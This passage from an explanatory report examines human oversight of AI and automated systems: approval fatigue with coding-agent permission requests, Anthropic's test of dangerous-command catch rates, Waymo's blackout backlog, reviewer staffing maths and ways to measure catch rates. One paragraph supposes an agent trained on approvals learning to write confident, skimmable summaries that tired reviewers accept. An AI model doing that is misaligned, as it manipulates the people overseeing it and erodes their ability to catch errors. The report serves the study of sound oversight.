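Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code adds nothing without extra human work. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero.

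A simplified version with one stage shows how severe this is. Suppose code X and human effort H matter equally and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the code term in the formula falls to zero while the human-effort term stays the same. The equal weights are invented, and the real model links several stages, but output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

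Human review is an obvious possible bottleneck, and Demirer and colleagues name it as one, but their data don't isolate its effect. Much of the drop occurs between lines of code and commits, before any colleague has seen the work, and may partly reflect wordy AI code. Between pull requests and releases, teams also have to test the product and decide what to include. Some teams release on a fixed schedule, so their number of releases wouldn't increase however many changes they approved.

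The figures also can't show whether reviewers became less careful, because the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. They found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

The company that He and colleagues studied didn't have this delay in merging. It still merged 85% of its pull requests, down from 91%, because so many no longer waited for a person. Its shortage of reviewers led mainly to missing checks. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer's advice to look at where people spend too much time "and see how AI can resolve that". For code review, this is safe only if the AI reviewer catches the errors, which researchers have just begun to test.

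### Asking permission hundreds of times

Programmers also supervise AI agents as the agents work. An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command, because a careless command can delete files or publish private data. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who repeatedly get such requests develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. They add that relying on agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them.

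Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. In their position paper, which draws on other people's research, they present this loop as a risk and don't measure it. One of their proposals is to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. That might help, but approval fatigue can occur without such targets.

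The best published numbers come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone proves little, because most requests are for harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back on some things, though they may often reject a plan just because they want a different feature.

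Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

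The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A person who checked everything the classifier let through, as attentively as the testers did, would have caught about 5% of those misses. The person might catch more with only a few requests a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic used these results to justify a product change, and it reports that some business customers ship about 25% more pull requests with auto mode. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes couldn't damage anything they cared about, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own files. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, real users could do much better than the 13.6% catch rate and still miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that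 people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the weakness by deliberately wearing reviewers down.

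In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made the same point to the technology site The Register. People who must keep approving an agent's actions start well, he said, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who hear so many false alarms that they eventually miss a real emergency. According to The Next Web's report on the interview, he would instead record who deployed each agent and hold that person responsible for what it does, while automatic limits block destructive actions. Holding people responsible gives them a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't stop a bad command that is already running.

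Amazon's guidance for AWS customers, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", but it keeps human approval for risky actions such as financial transactions and deleting data. It also calls for fixed rules to decide which actions are risky, because malicious instructions that mislead the agent could also mislead a language model reading the same material.

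Amazon had also recently added human checks to its own software work, after its retail website suffered four serious incidents in a single week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported the incidents in March and linked them to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. The new checks are additional reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Studying a few important changes is very different work from clicking through a hundred permission requests. But if nearly all changes become AI-assisted, as they did at the company that ordered output to double, the senior engineers will also have too much to review, unless Amazon narrows the rule or gives them more time.

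## How to staff a human fallback

Amazon's rule works only if the company has enough senior engineers to read the changes. Any employer with a human fallback has to work out how many people it needs. Telephone engineers solved a version of this problem over a century ago, when they worked out how many operators and lines an exchange needed. Employers can use their method to predict how long items will wait for a reviewer, but not how well the reviewer will check them.

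### From escalations to people

Suppose a system produces 1,200 outputs an hour and passes 5% of them to people, who therefore receive 60. If each takes 10 minutes, 10 hours of work arrive every hour. This is the offered load:

a = λ × h

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and h is the handle time in hours. The unit is the erlang, after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang. A load of 10 erlangs is enough to keep 10 people busy all the time, and with c reviewers the utilisation is a/c.

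Ten reviewers would still be too few. Some minutes bring three escalations and others none, and reviewers can't use a quiet minute to work on items that haven't arrived yet. With exactly 10 people, the queue would keep growing. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new item has to wait:

P(wait) = A / (S + A)

where A = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a), and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!. The average wait, counting items that don't wait at all, is

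W = P(wait) × h/(c − a).

The table applies these formulas to the example. The last column shows what happens if the system passes on 5.5% of its outputs instead of 5%.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Items that wait | Items that wait over 5 minutes | Average wait | Average wait with 66 escalations an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 41% | 6.8 minutes | grows without limit |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 17% | 2.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
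| 14 | 71% | 17% | 2% | 26 seconds | 1 minute |

Adding a twelfth reviewer cuts the average wait by two-thirds. With 14, reviewers are idle more than a quarter of the time. This slack keeps waits short when a few more items arrive, though it may look wasteful to a manager. Reviewers can use it for work they can drop at any moment.

Keeping 14 reviewers on duty day and night takes 14 × 168 = 2,352 hours of review a week. If a full-time employee supplies 30 hours a week after holidays, illness, training and breaks, the employer needs about 78 employees. The manager should also calculate the number of reviewers needed for each part of the day. If 60 cases an hour is the average of 30 at night and 90 in the afternoon, 14 reviewers are too many at night and too few in the afternoon, when each hour's cases take 15 hours to review.

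### Why small teams need proportionally more spare people

A common shortcut for the number of reviewers is the square-root rule:

c = a + β√a

The manager chooses β according to how much waiting is acceptable. With β = 1, roughly a quarter of items wait. The square root appears because the number of items in progress typically varies by about √a around its average.

| Offered load | Spare reviewers (β = 1) | Spare reviewers as a share of the load |
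|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |

A team with 100 times the work needs only 10 times as many spare people, because a burst of cases from one customer often coincides with a lull from another. A small hospital team that copied a huge call centre's 5% staffing margin would have almost no spare capacity.

Splitting a team increases the number of spare reviewers it needs. If an employer divides a load of 100 into four specialist queues of 25, it needs 20 spare reviewers instead of 10. The separate queues that Chatterjee and colleagues propose for content moderators would also require more spare reviewers. They can still be worthwhile, since specialists who work about 9% faster without being less careful would offset the extra staffing, and they may also be more accurate.

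Waits also depend on how much handle times vary. Erlang C assumes a fixed pattern of many short items and a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo use a formula for a single shared queue in which the wait is proportional to (1 + CV²)/2, where CV is the standard deviation of the handle time divided by its average. This factor is 1 for the pattern that Erlang C assumes. If 90% of items take 4 minutes and 10% take 64, the average handle time is still 10 minutes, but the factor is 2.1. As a rough approximation for a team, this would raise the average wait with 11 reviewers from 6.8 minutes to over 14.

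AI help can therefore reduce the average time per item and still lengthen the queue, if most drafts need only a glance but a few cause hours of rework. Suppose it cuts the average human time, including rework, by a fifth. According to Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, a team that was busy half the time will have longer waits if 1 + CV² rises by more than 88%. For a team that was busy 90% of the time, it would have to rise more than fourfold, because saving time shortens waits much more when a team is busier. A manager needs to record the spread of handle times as well as the average.

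### When reviewers speed up to clear the queue

The formulas treat handle time as fixed. If the 11 reviewers in the example spend 9 minutes on each item instead of 10, the average wait falls from 6.8 minutes to 1.9. That shortens the wait more than adding a twelfth reviewer would, and it adds nothing to wages. A manager who looks only at waiting times will conclude that 11 people are enough.

In *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, KC and Terwiesch (2009) used hospital records to test whether people work at a fixed speed. When the load on staff who move patients around the hospital rose by 20%, each trip took 30 seconds less. In heart and chest surgery, a 10% higher load shortened patients' stays by two days. But long periods of high load, which KC and Terwiesch call overwork, slowed the work again. In surgery, a 10% increase in overwork was also associated with a 2% higher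 risk of death.

Hospital paperwork is closer to what reviewers do. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that busier doctors in a trauma department classified fewer of their discharged patients as high-severity, a status that raised the hospital's payment by 48% on average. They attribute this to less careful record-keeping and estimate it cost the department 1.1% of its annual revenue. The patients were presumably just as ill, so the doctors were leaving out details that take time to document.

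The harm may also start suddenly. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015) analysed the records of 82,280 patients with serious conditions in 83 German hospitals. They estimate that deaths began to rise once a department was more than 92.5% full. Among the 17% of patients who experienced this crowding in their first week, it accounted for one death in seven.

More work isn't always harmful. *When Does the Devil Make Work?* (2014), by Tan and Netessine, found that waiters in a restaurant chain sold more as they got more tables, up to a point. Tan and Netessine estimate that the chain could have raised sales by 3% while cutting labour costs by 17%. Some fallbacks may be similarly overstaffed, especially if reviewers get bored.

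All of these studies are observational, and a full hospital ward differs from a queue of chatbot transcripts, so employers should not treat 92.5% as a safe utilisation for reviewers. But the studies give good reason to doubt a staffing plan that assumes people work at the same speed whatever the load. An employer can check this by comparing handle times for similar items in busy and quiet hours. If handle times fall when the queue is long, the reviewers are making up for a shortage of staff, and the manager should use the quiet-hour figure to calculate how many people the team needs.

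### When every car asks at once

Erlang C and the square-root rule also assume that items arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car could also ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

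Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo says they had no notable difficulty with dark traffic signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual number, and cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

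The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many of these may have been caused by things like ordinary traffic jams. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to move it.

The day's total requests were probably manageable. Suppose each of the 7,000 crossings led to one request that took an employee one minute. (Waymo hasn't published either figure.) That makes 117 hours of work, enough for about 11 people if the requests were spread evenly over 11 hours. If they all arrived within one hour, they would occupy 117 people. The square-root rule would add only three or four spare people to a team of 11, because it allows for chance variation, not for a blackout that affects every car in the area.

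Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one person for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on a normal day. Outsiders can't calculate the offered load because they don't know how often the cars send requests for help. All seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose this.

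The backlog also made itself worse. Some stalled robotaxis blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff who help each car separately may then answer a request from a car that can't move until another car does. Handling requests in order of arrival works poorly in this situation.

People who phoned for help had similar trouble. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city also records a car blocking firefighters at the burning substation shortly after 2:18 p.m., long before the surge that Waymo describes. First responders moved at least four cars according to the city and two according to Waymo.

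Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). That seems right, because the cars handled uncertainty as designed, but the company had no adequate plan for hundreds of them doing so at once.

Waymo's staff shortage was visible in the street because the cars waited for an answer. In most of the earlier cases, an overloaded reviewer could clear the queue by approving items unread, which hides the shortage.

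Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company also introduced a system for prioritising operational problems and gave hotline staff more training, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

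City supervisors also worried that some of the remote staff work in the Philippines. The distance probably mattered little, because the cars were waiting for minutes, and Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for staff in the US.

California now requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company can use Erlang C to staff that hotline for an ordinary day. For a blackout or an earthquake, it has to estimate how many calls would come at once and arrange for enough people to answer them.

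### Meeting capacity by escalating less

Marking a blackout area reduces the load on remote staff by letting the cars make more decisions themselves. This may be safe. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days, and remote staff also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. But Waymo hasn't published how often its staff told a car not to cross a dark junction, so we can't judge how useful the confirmations were.

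Any employer can cut the number of items to what its reviewers can handle by raising the threshold for escalation. With a shorter queue, reviewers have enough time for each item and may even catch a larger share of the errors in the items they see, but nobody reviews the errors that are no longer escalated.

American banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and file a suspicious activity report when they find them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Statement of Facts*, which US Bancorp accepted as accurate, describes how the company, the parent of what was then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, used software that scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. For years, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of one for every transaction above a certain level of risk.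 It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing.

For much of this period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. It ran 22 rules to detect specific warning signs, and capped the alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. In June 2013 a report on wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, some perhaps more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

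The bank admitted in an internal document from 2005 that its limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". Its memos usually justified the lower cap on the grounds that the rules found suspicious activity more often than the general score did, so investigators should concentrate on them. A team with limited time should start with the most promising cases, but that doesn't explain why the bank capped the most productive rules too.

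Each month, the bank's staff also investigated a small sample of transactions that fell just short of producing an alert, to see what the alerts were missing. By October 2009 they had tested 47, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report. That is 36%, though the figure in the memo reporting the results is 26%. The officer in charge of the programme warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. Nobody replied, and the officer asked again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

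In November 2011 an employee reported that over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the tested alerts from four rules had deserved a report. The bank stopped the testing in April 2012, mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it didn't have the staff to investigate. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually exceed the threshold anyway, but fewer than half of those in the small sample behind this claim had done so.

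A new officer ordered the bank to stop generating a fixed number of alerts from the general score. In February 2013 the bank switched to score thresholds, which it chose to produce about 500 alerts a month. The software's settings don't show whether a threshold was based on risk or on staffing, so an auditor has to ask how the bank chose the threshold and what it found just below it.

The bank later re-examined six months of transactions without the caps and with other gaps in its monitoring closed. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, covering $719 million. About 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, a much smaller share than in the tests. This may be because the tests sampled cases just below the cut-off, while many of the additional alerts were probably further down. An employer that samples only near the cut-off shouldn't apply the result to everything below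 it.

Reviewing those alerts at the time would have added about 4,000 a month, or over 130 for each of 30 investigators. They couldn't have handled the extra alerts just by working harder. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

In February 2018 US Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, an announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The penalty also covered the bank's failure to report one large customer in time. Employing 200 more investigators for five years would have cost $100 million if each had cost $100,000 a year.

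Every human fallback has a cut-off, because people can't check everything. An employer can defend basing the cut-off on staffing if it openly estimates what it is missing and someone with the power to hire accepts that risk. US Bancorp instead stopped measuring what it missed and hid its staffing-based caps from its regulator.

### Limits on each reviewer's work

One way to protect the check is to give difficult items more time. The US patent office already does this by field. Naito proposes scoring each item by features that a computer can count, so that nobody has to read it first to decide how long the reading should take. For a patent application, these features might be the numbers of claims, pages and cited references, so an application with 50 claims and 120 pages would count for much more than one with three claims and ten pages.

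Naito calls the score a proposal and hasn't validated it. Counting probably works better for patents than for a two-line post that may be a joke. No one has tested whether reviewers catch more errors when their time depends on such a score.

A cap on each person's daily or hourly items, like the limit on Pap slides, keeps the fastest workers from speeding up without limit, but it requires enough staff. If 12 reviewers may each take at most five items an hour, they can finish 60. If an average of 60 items an hour arrive at random times, the queue will keep growing. Fourteen reviewers could finish 70 an hour. The laboratory studies in which technologists sped up support having a cap, but they tested the faster pace, not the cap, and they can't show where to set it for other kinds of work.

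Breaks may not help, even though vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge suggest that attention fades after half an hour. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of nearly 1.2 million women in England. Two people read each mammogram, and some pairs read each batch in opposite orders. If readers missed more cancers toward the end of a batch, opposite orders should have raised the detection rate, since one reader would be fresh when the other was tired. The rate was 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and readers didn't find fewer cancers as a batch went on.

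The result suggests that an employer shouldn't count on scheduled breaks to make up for too little time per item. It doesn't justify abolishing breaks, because the people studied were trained specialists who could take breaks when they wanted. Ten minutes off in every hour also removes a sixth of the team's capacity, so an employer who wants 14 people reviewing at any time needs 17 on shift. Rotating people between review and other work requires similar extra staff if the other work can't wait. No one has tested whether rotation raises the catch rate for AI output.

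### Reserve staff and a slower machine

Reserve staff can cover occasional surges at a lower cost than a permanently larger team. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that German hospitals could prevent as many deaths by adding staff only when wards are nearly full as by employing extra staff permanently, at over 40% less cost. They calculated this from their model and didn't test it in a hospital.

A reserve needs training and regular practice, or its members will have to learn the job during the emergency. They also need to be free when everyone else is busy. Waymo's staff in Arizona, for example, can help with a blackout in San Francisco but may be less available if a storm is disrupting Phoenix.

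If the reserve isn't enough, the employer can slow the automated system until people catch up. A simple rule is to stop new work when the queue reaches a certain length. If 12 reviewers each take 10 minutes per item, they need about 17 minutes to clear a queue of 20. A company that wants shorter waits than that should pause the system before the queue reaches 20.

Waymo's experience shows how early the pause has to come. The city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended its service, because the cars were still on the road. Waymo let riders finish their trips, and the power company had been too optimistic about when the lights would come back, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Taxis are especially hard to pause because a stopped car can strand its passenger or block an ambulance. A coding agent can stop between tasks without those risks.

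The employer also has to decide what happens to the items it holds back. An insurer without enough doctors to review its denials could pay the small claims, and a bank could delay an unusual transfer. These choices cost money or annoy customers, so managers will be tempted to accept the system's decisions without human review.

An institution can limit submissions that come from outside. Naito proposes capping the total load admitted for review, and argues that slowing the growth of that load delays overload for longer than a one-off reduction. If the load grows by 30% a year, even a permanent 95% cut delays overload by only 11.4 years, whereas halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. In Naito's simulations, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding staff alone. These results depend on assumed numbers, and in most simulations the advantage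 disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

Naito notes that the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026. But the total can still grow if more people submit.

Whether slowing a machine preserves reviewers' catch rate is also untested. Like adding staff, it should work because it leaves more time per item, but the queue could still make people hurry before the pause begins.

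### Assigning cases within human capacity

Most systems escalate the cases with the lowest confidence scores. This can waste reviewers' time. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of being wrong about case A, and a reviewer has a 38% chance. For case B, the system's chance is 30% and the reviewer's is 10%. The system's confidence is lower for A, but a reviewer with time for only one case should take B, because review reduces the chance of an error by 20 percentage points for B and only two for A.

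*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for dividing cases between a machine and human reviewers. The algorithm estimates how likely the machine and each reviewer are to be wrong about each case, then assigns the cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more than they can handle. In tests on bank fraud, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods.

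However, those tests used simulated reviewers, whose error rates didn't rise with fatigue or workload, as real people's may. The algorithm also relies on the employer to state each person's capacity correctly. If the employer enters the number of cases people get through when they rush, the algorithm will assign them that many. The method hasn't been tested with real staff under time pressure.

A calculation that assigns only as many cases as the staff can take could also hide a shortage as effectively as US Bancorp's caps did, because the queue never grows. The employer can avoid this by running the calculation again with one more reviewer. If the expected cost falls by more than a reviewer's salary, the team is too small.

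## How to measure whether the human check works

Before hiring another reviewer or changing a time target, an employer needs to know how many of the machine's errors the reviewers catch now. The accuracy of the final outputs is a poor measure of this when the machine is usually right.

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs and 980 are right. A reviewer who approves everything unread has 98% accuracy and a catch rate of zero. A careful reviewer catches 15 of the 20 errors but wrongly changes 10 good outputs, which leaves 15 wrong outputs and an accuracy of 98.5%. Their accuracy differs by only half a percentage point, so the two reviewers look almost the same on a performance chart.

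If the careful reviewer had wrongly changed 20 good outputs, accuracy would have been 97.5%, lower than with no review. That reviewer could still be worth employing. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly changed output, the review would have cut total harm by about two-thirds.

### Skill and reluctance

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The decision threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer objects. The usual measure of sensitivity is

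d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the catch rate and F is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(75%) is 0.67. For the careful reviewer, H is 75% and F is 1%, which gives a d′ of about 3.

The table adds a reviewer with the same d′ but a higher threshold, and one with a d′ of only 1.5.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 20) | Good outputs wrongly changed (of 980) | Override rate | Final accuracy |
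|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Careful | 15 | 10 | 2.5% | 98.5% |
| Equally skilled, more reluctant | 10 | 1 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Less skilled | 6 | 19 | 2.5% | 96.7% |

The reluctant reviewer misses twice as many errors as the careful one but has the highest accuracy in the table. A manager who rewards accuracy would therefore encourage reviewers to object less.

The override rate is no better, since the careful reviewer and the less skilled one both change 2.5% of outputs. But it does set an upper limit on the share of errors reviewers catch. If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change only 0.1% of all outputs, they catch at most one error in 20.

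A quota could plausibly make reviewers less sensitive, because they look at less evidence, or raise their threshold for objecting, because objecting takes longer. A shorter rejection form might fix the second problem but not the first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task and lists too little viewing time among the reasons people fail to notice a problem. It also covers whether they have the right information. More time won't help an insurance doctor who never sees the patient's file.

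d′ can change even when only the screener's threshold has moved. In a simulated baggage-screening task, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) found that an adjusted measure was more valid. Under that adjustment's assumptions, a screener who only became more reluctant to flag bags would get a higher d′ and so appear more skilled.

### Timings and escalated cases

Most employers already log how long each review takes, and the full distribution is more useful than the average. Nobody reads a 250-word letter in four seconds, so a cluster of four-second approvals shows that reviewers are skipping the text. Review times that are no longer for long items than for short ones are also a bad sign.

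A short review can still be a good one. The airport screeners tested in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) averaged less than four seconds per X-ray image and still found about 86% of the test threats. A long review time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open during a break.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about warnings from hospital software. The doctors described clicking warnings away automatically, but some of their quick dismissals, which researchers often treat as evidence of fatigue, involved warnings that had still prompted them to think. Other doctors found warnings tiring because they took so much effort to interpret, which would show up in a log as a long and apparently careful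 review.

Accuracy on escalated items has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out the errors the machine doesn't escalate. Suppose the machine escalates 50 of its 1,000 outputs, including 12 of the 20 errors, and people correct 11 of them. They have caught 92% of the errors they saw but only 55% of all errors. If the employer then escalates just 25 outputs, with eight errors, and people correct all eight, the team's accuracy rises to 100% while the overall catch rate falls to 40%. The measure is useful for training the team, but an employer also has to check a sample of what the machine didn't escalate. US Bancorp checked such a sample but stopped when the results became inconvenient.

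### Second opinions and later outcomes

In a blind second review, another person judges the same item without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The employer can then estimate the first reviewer's catch rate as the share of errors caught by the second reviewer that the first also caught. This works only if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated.

Suppose there are 100 errors, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Both reviewers catch all the easy ones and a quarter of the hard ones, so each has a true catch rate of 70%. The second reviewer finds 70 errors, and the first will have found about 62 or 63 of those. The estimated catch rate is 89%, because the calculation leaves out the errors both reviewers missed.

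A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite laboratory work in which people tended to miss the same targets as their partners, though other experiments have found more benefit from a second reader. A second reviewer on the same quota will probably also take the same shortcuts, so the employer should give that person ample time. Content moderation audits have the same limitation if the auditor is also rushed.

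The second reviewer can also work without seeing the machine's answer, which removes the anchoring found in the experiment with alien patients. This is the best way to find errors that look convincing once a machine has suggested them. It takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task, and it produces false leads. If the reviewer disagrees with 5% of the good outputs, 1,000 items will yield 49 false leads and at most 20 real errors. Somebody then has to settle each disagreement, as a third radiologist does when two readers disagree in the Australian state of Victoria's breast screening programme.

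Later outcomes can show whether a decision was right without relying on another reviewer's opinion. HPV results helped settle doubtful Pap slides this way. Reverted code and successful appeals also provide evidence, but they cover a more selective set of cases. Outcomes often arrive late, and some never do. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

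Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge an old decision. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) note in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that estimates of missed breast cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rereading the old image knows that cancer appeared later. An employer who re-examines past approvals should therefore mix known failures with ordinary items without telling the reviewers which are which.

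### False threats in real suitcases

A seeded test is an item with a known right answer that an employer secretly places in the normal queue. Airports have used such tests for decades. Their system, threat image projection, inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives into the scans of real passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4% of them.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false threat. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records each false threat as found or missed. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

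*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at a European airport. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. This held only when the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them.

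For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the formula the researchers used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390. The airport put a false threat in 2.9% of bags, so a screener needed about 3,400 bags to complete 100 tests. At the same rate, an insurance reviewer who handled 100 claims a day would need about seven working weeks to complete 100 tests.

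The scores predicted who would find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger one is welcome.

A score can rank people correctly and still overstate how well all of them perform. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some showed a threat passing through another object, and others showed one where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Real threats are presumably harder to find than the ones in these images.

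*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests, in which an item can also get past other parts of the checkpoint, so it isn't directly comparable with a score on false threats. It is still a good reason not to assume that screeners with an 88% hit rate find 88% of real bombs.

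### Twenty minutes at the screen

EU rules have limited continuous viewing to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a 10-minute break or do another task. Buser's team found no X-ray research behind the 20-minute limit. An airport security expert told them it probably came from vigilance experiments.

In the 2023 trial, Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or about 20 minutes. After four months, the 22 people in the long-session group had found 85.5% of the false threats, and the 19 in the other group had found 85.7%. The long sessions averaged only 35 minutes, partly because screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the result doesn't justify requiring them to work for a full hour.

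Pace made more difference. In the long-session group, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute, and they also worked faster as a session went on. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, but it stayed stable at lower rates.

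This is some of the most direct evidence that a fast pace weakens a check in a real workplace. But nobody assigned the pace at random in either study, and busy periods may bring different passengers and bags. The effect was also small compared with the differences between screeners in the 2023 trial.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for tools. When the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate quadrupled. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to need more evidence before they report one.

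Evans and colleagues tested whether specialists do this too. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer, up from about 0.3%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12%.

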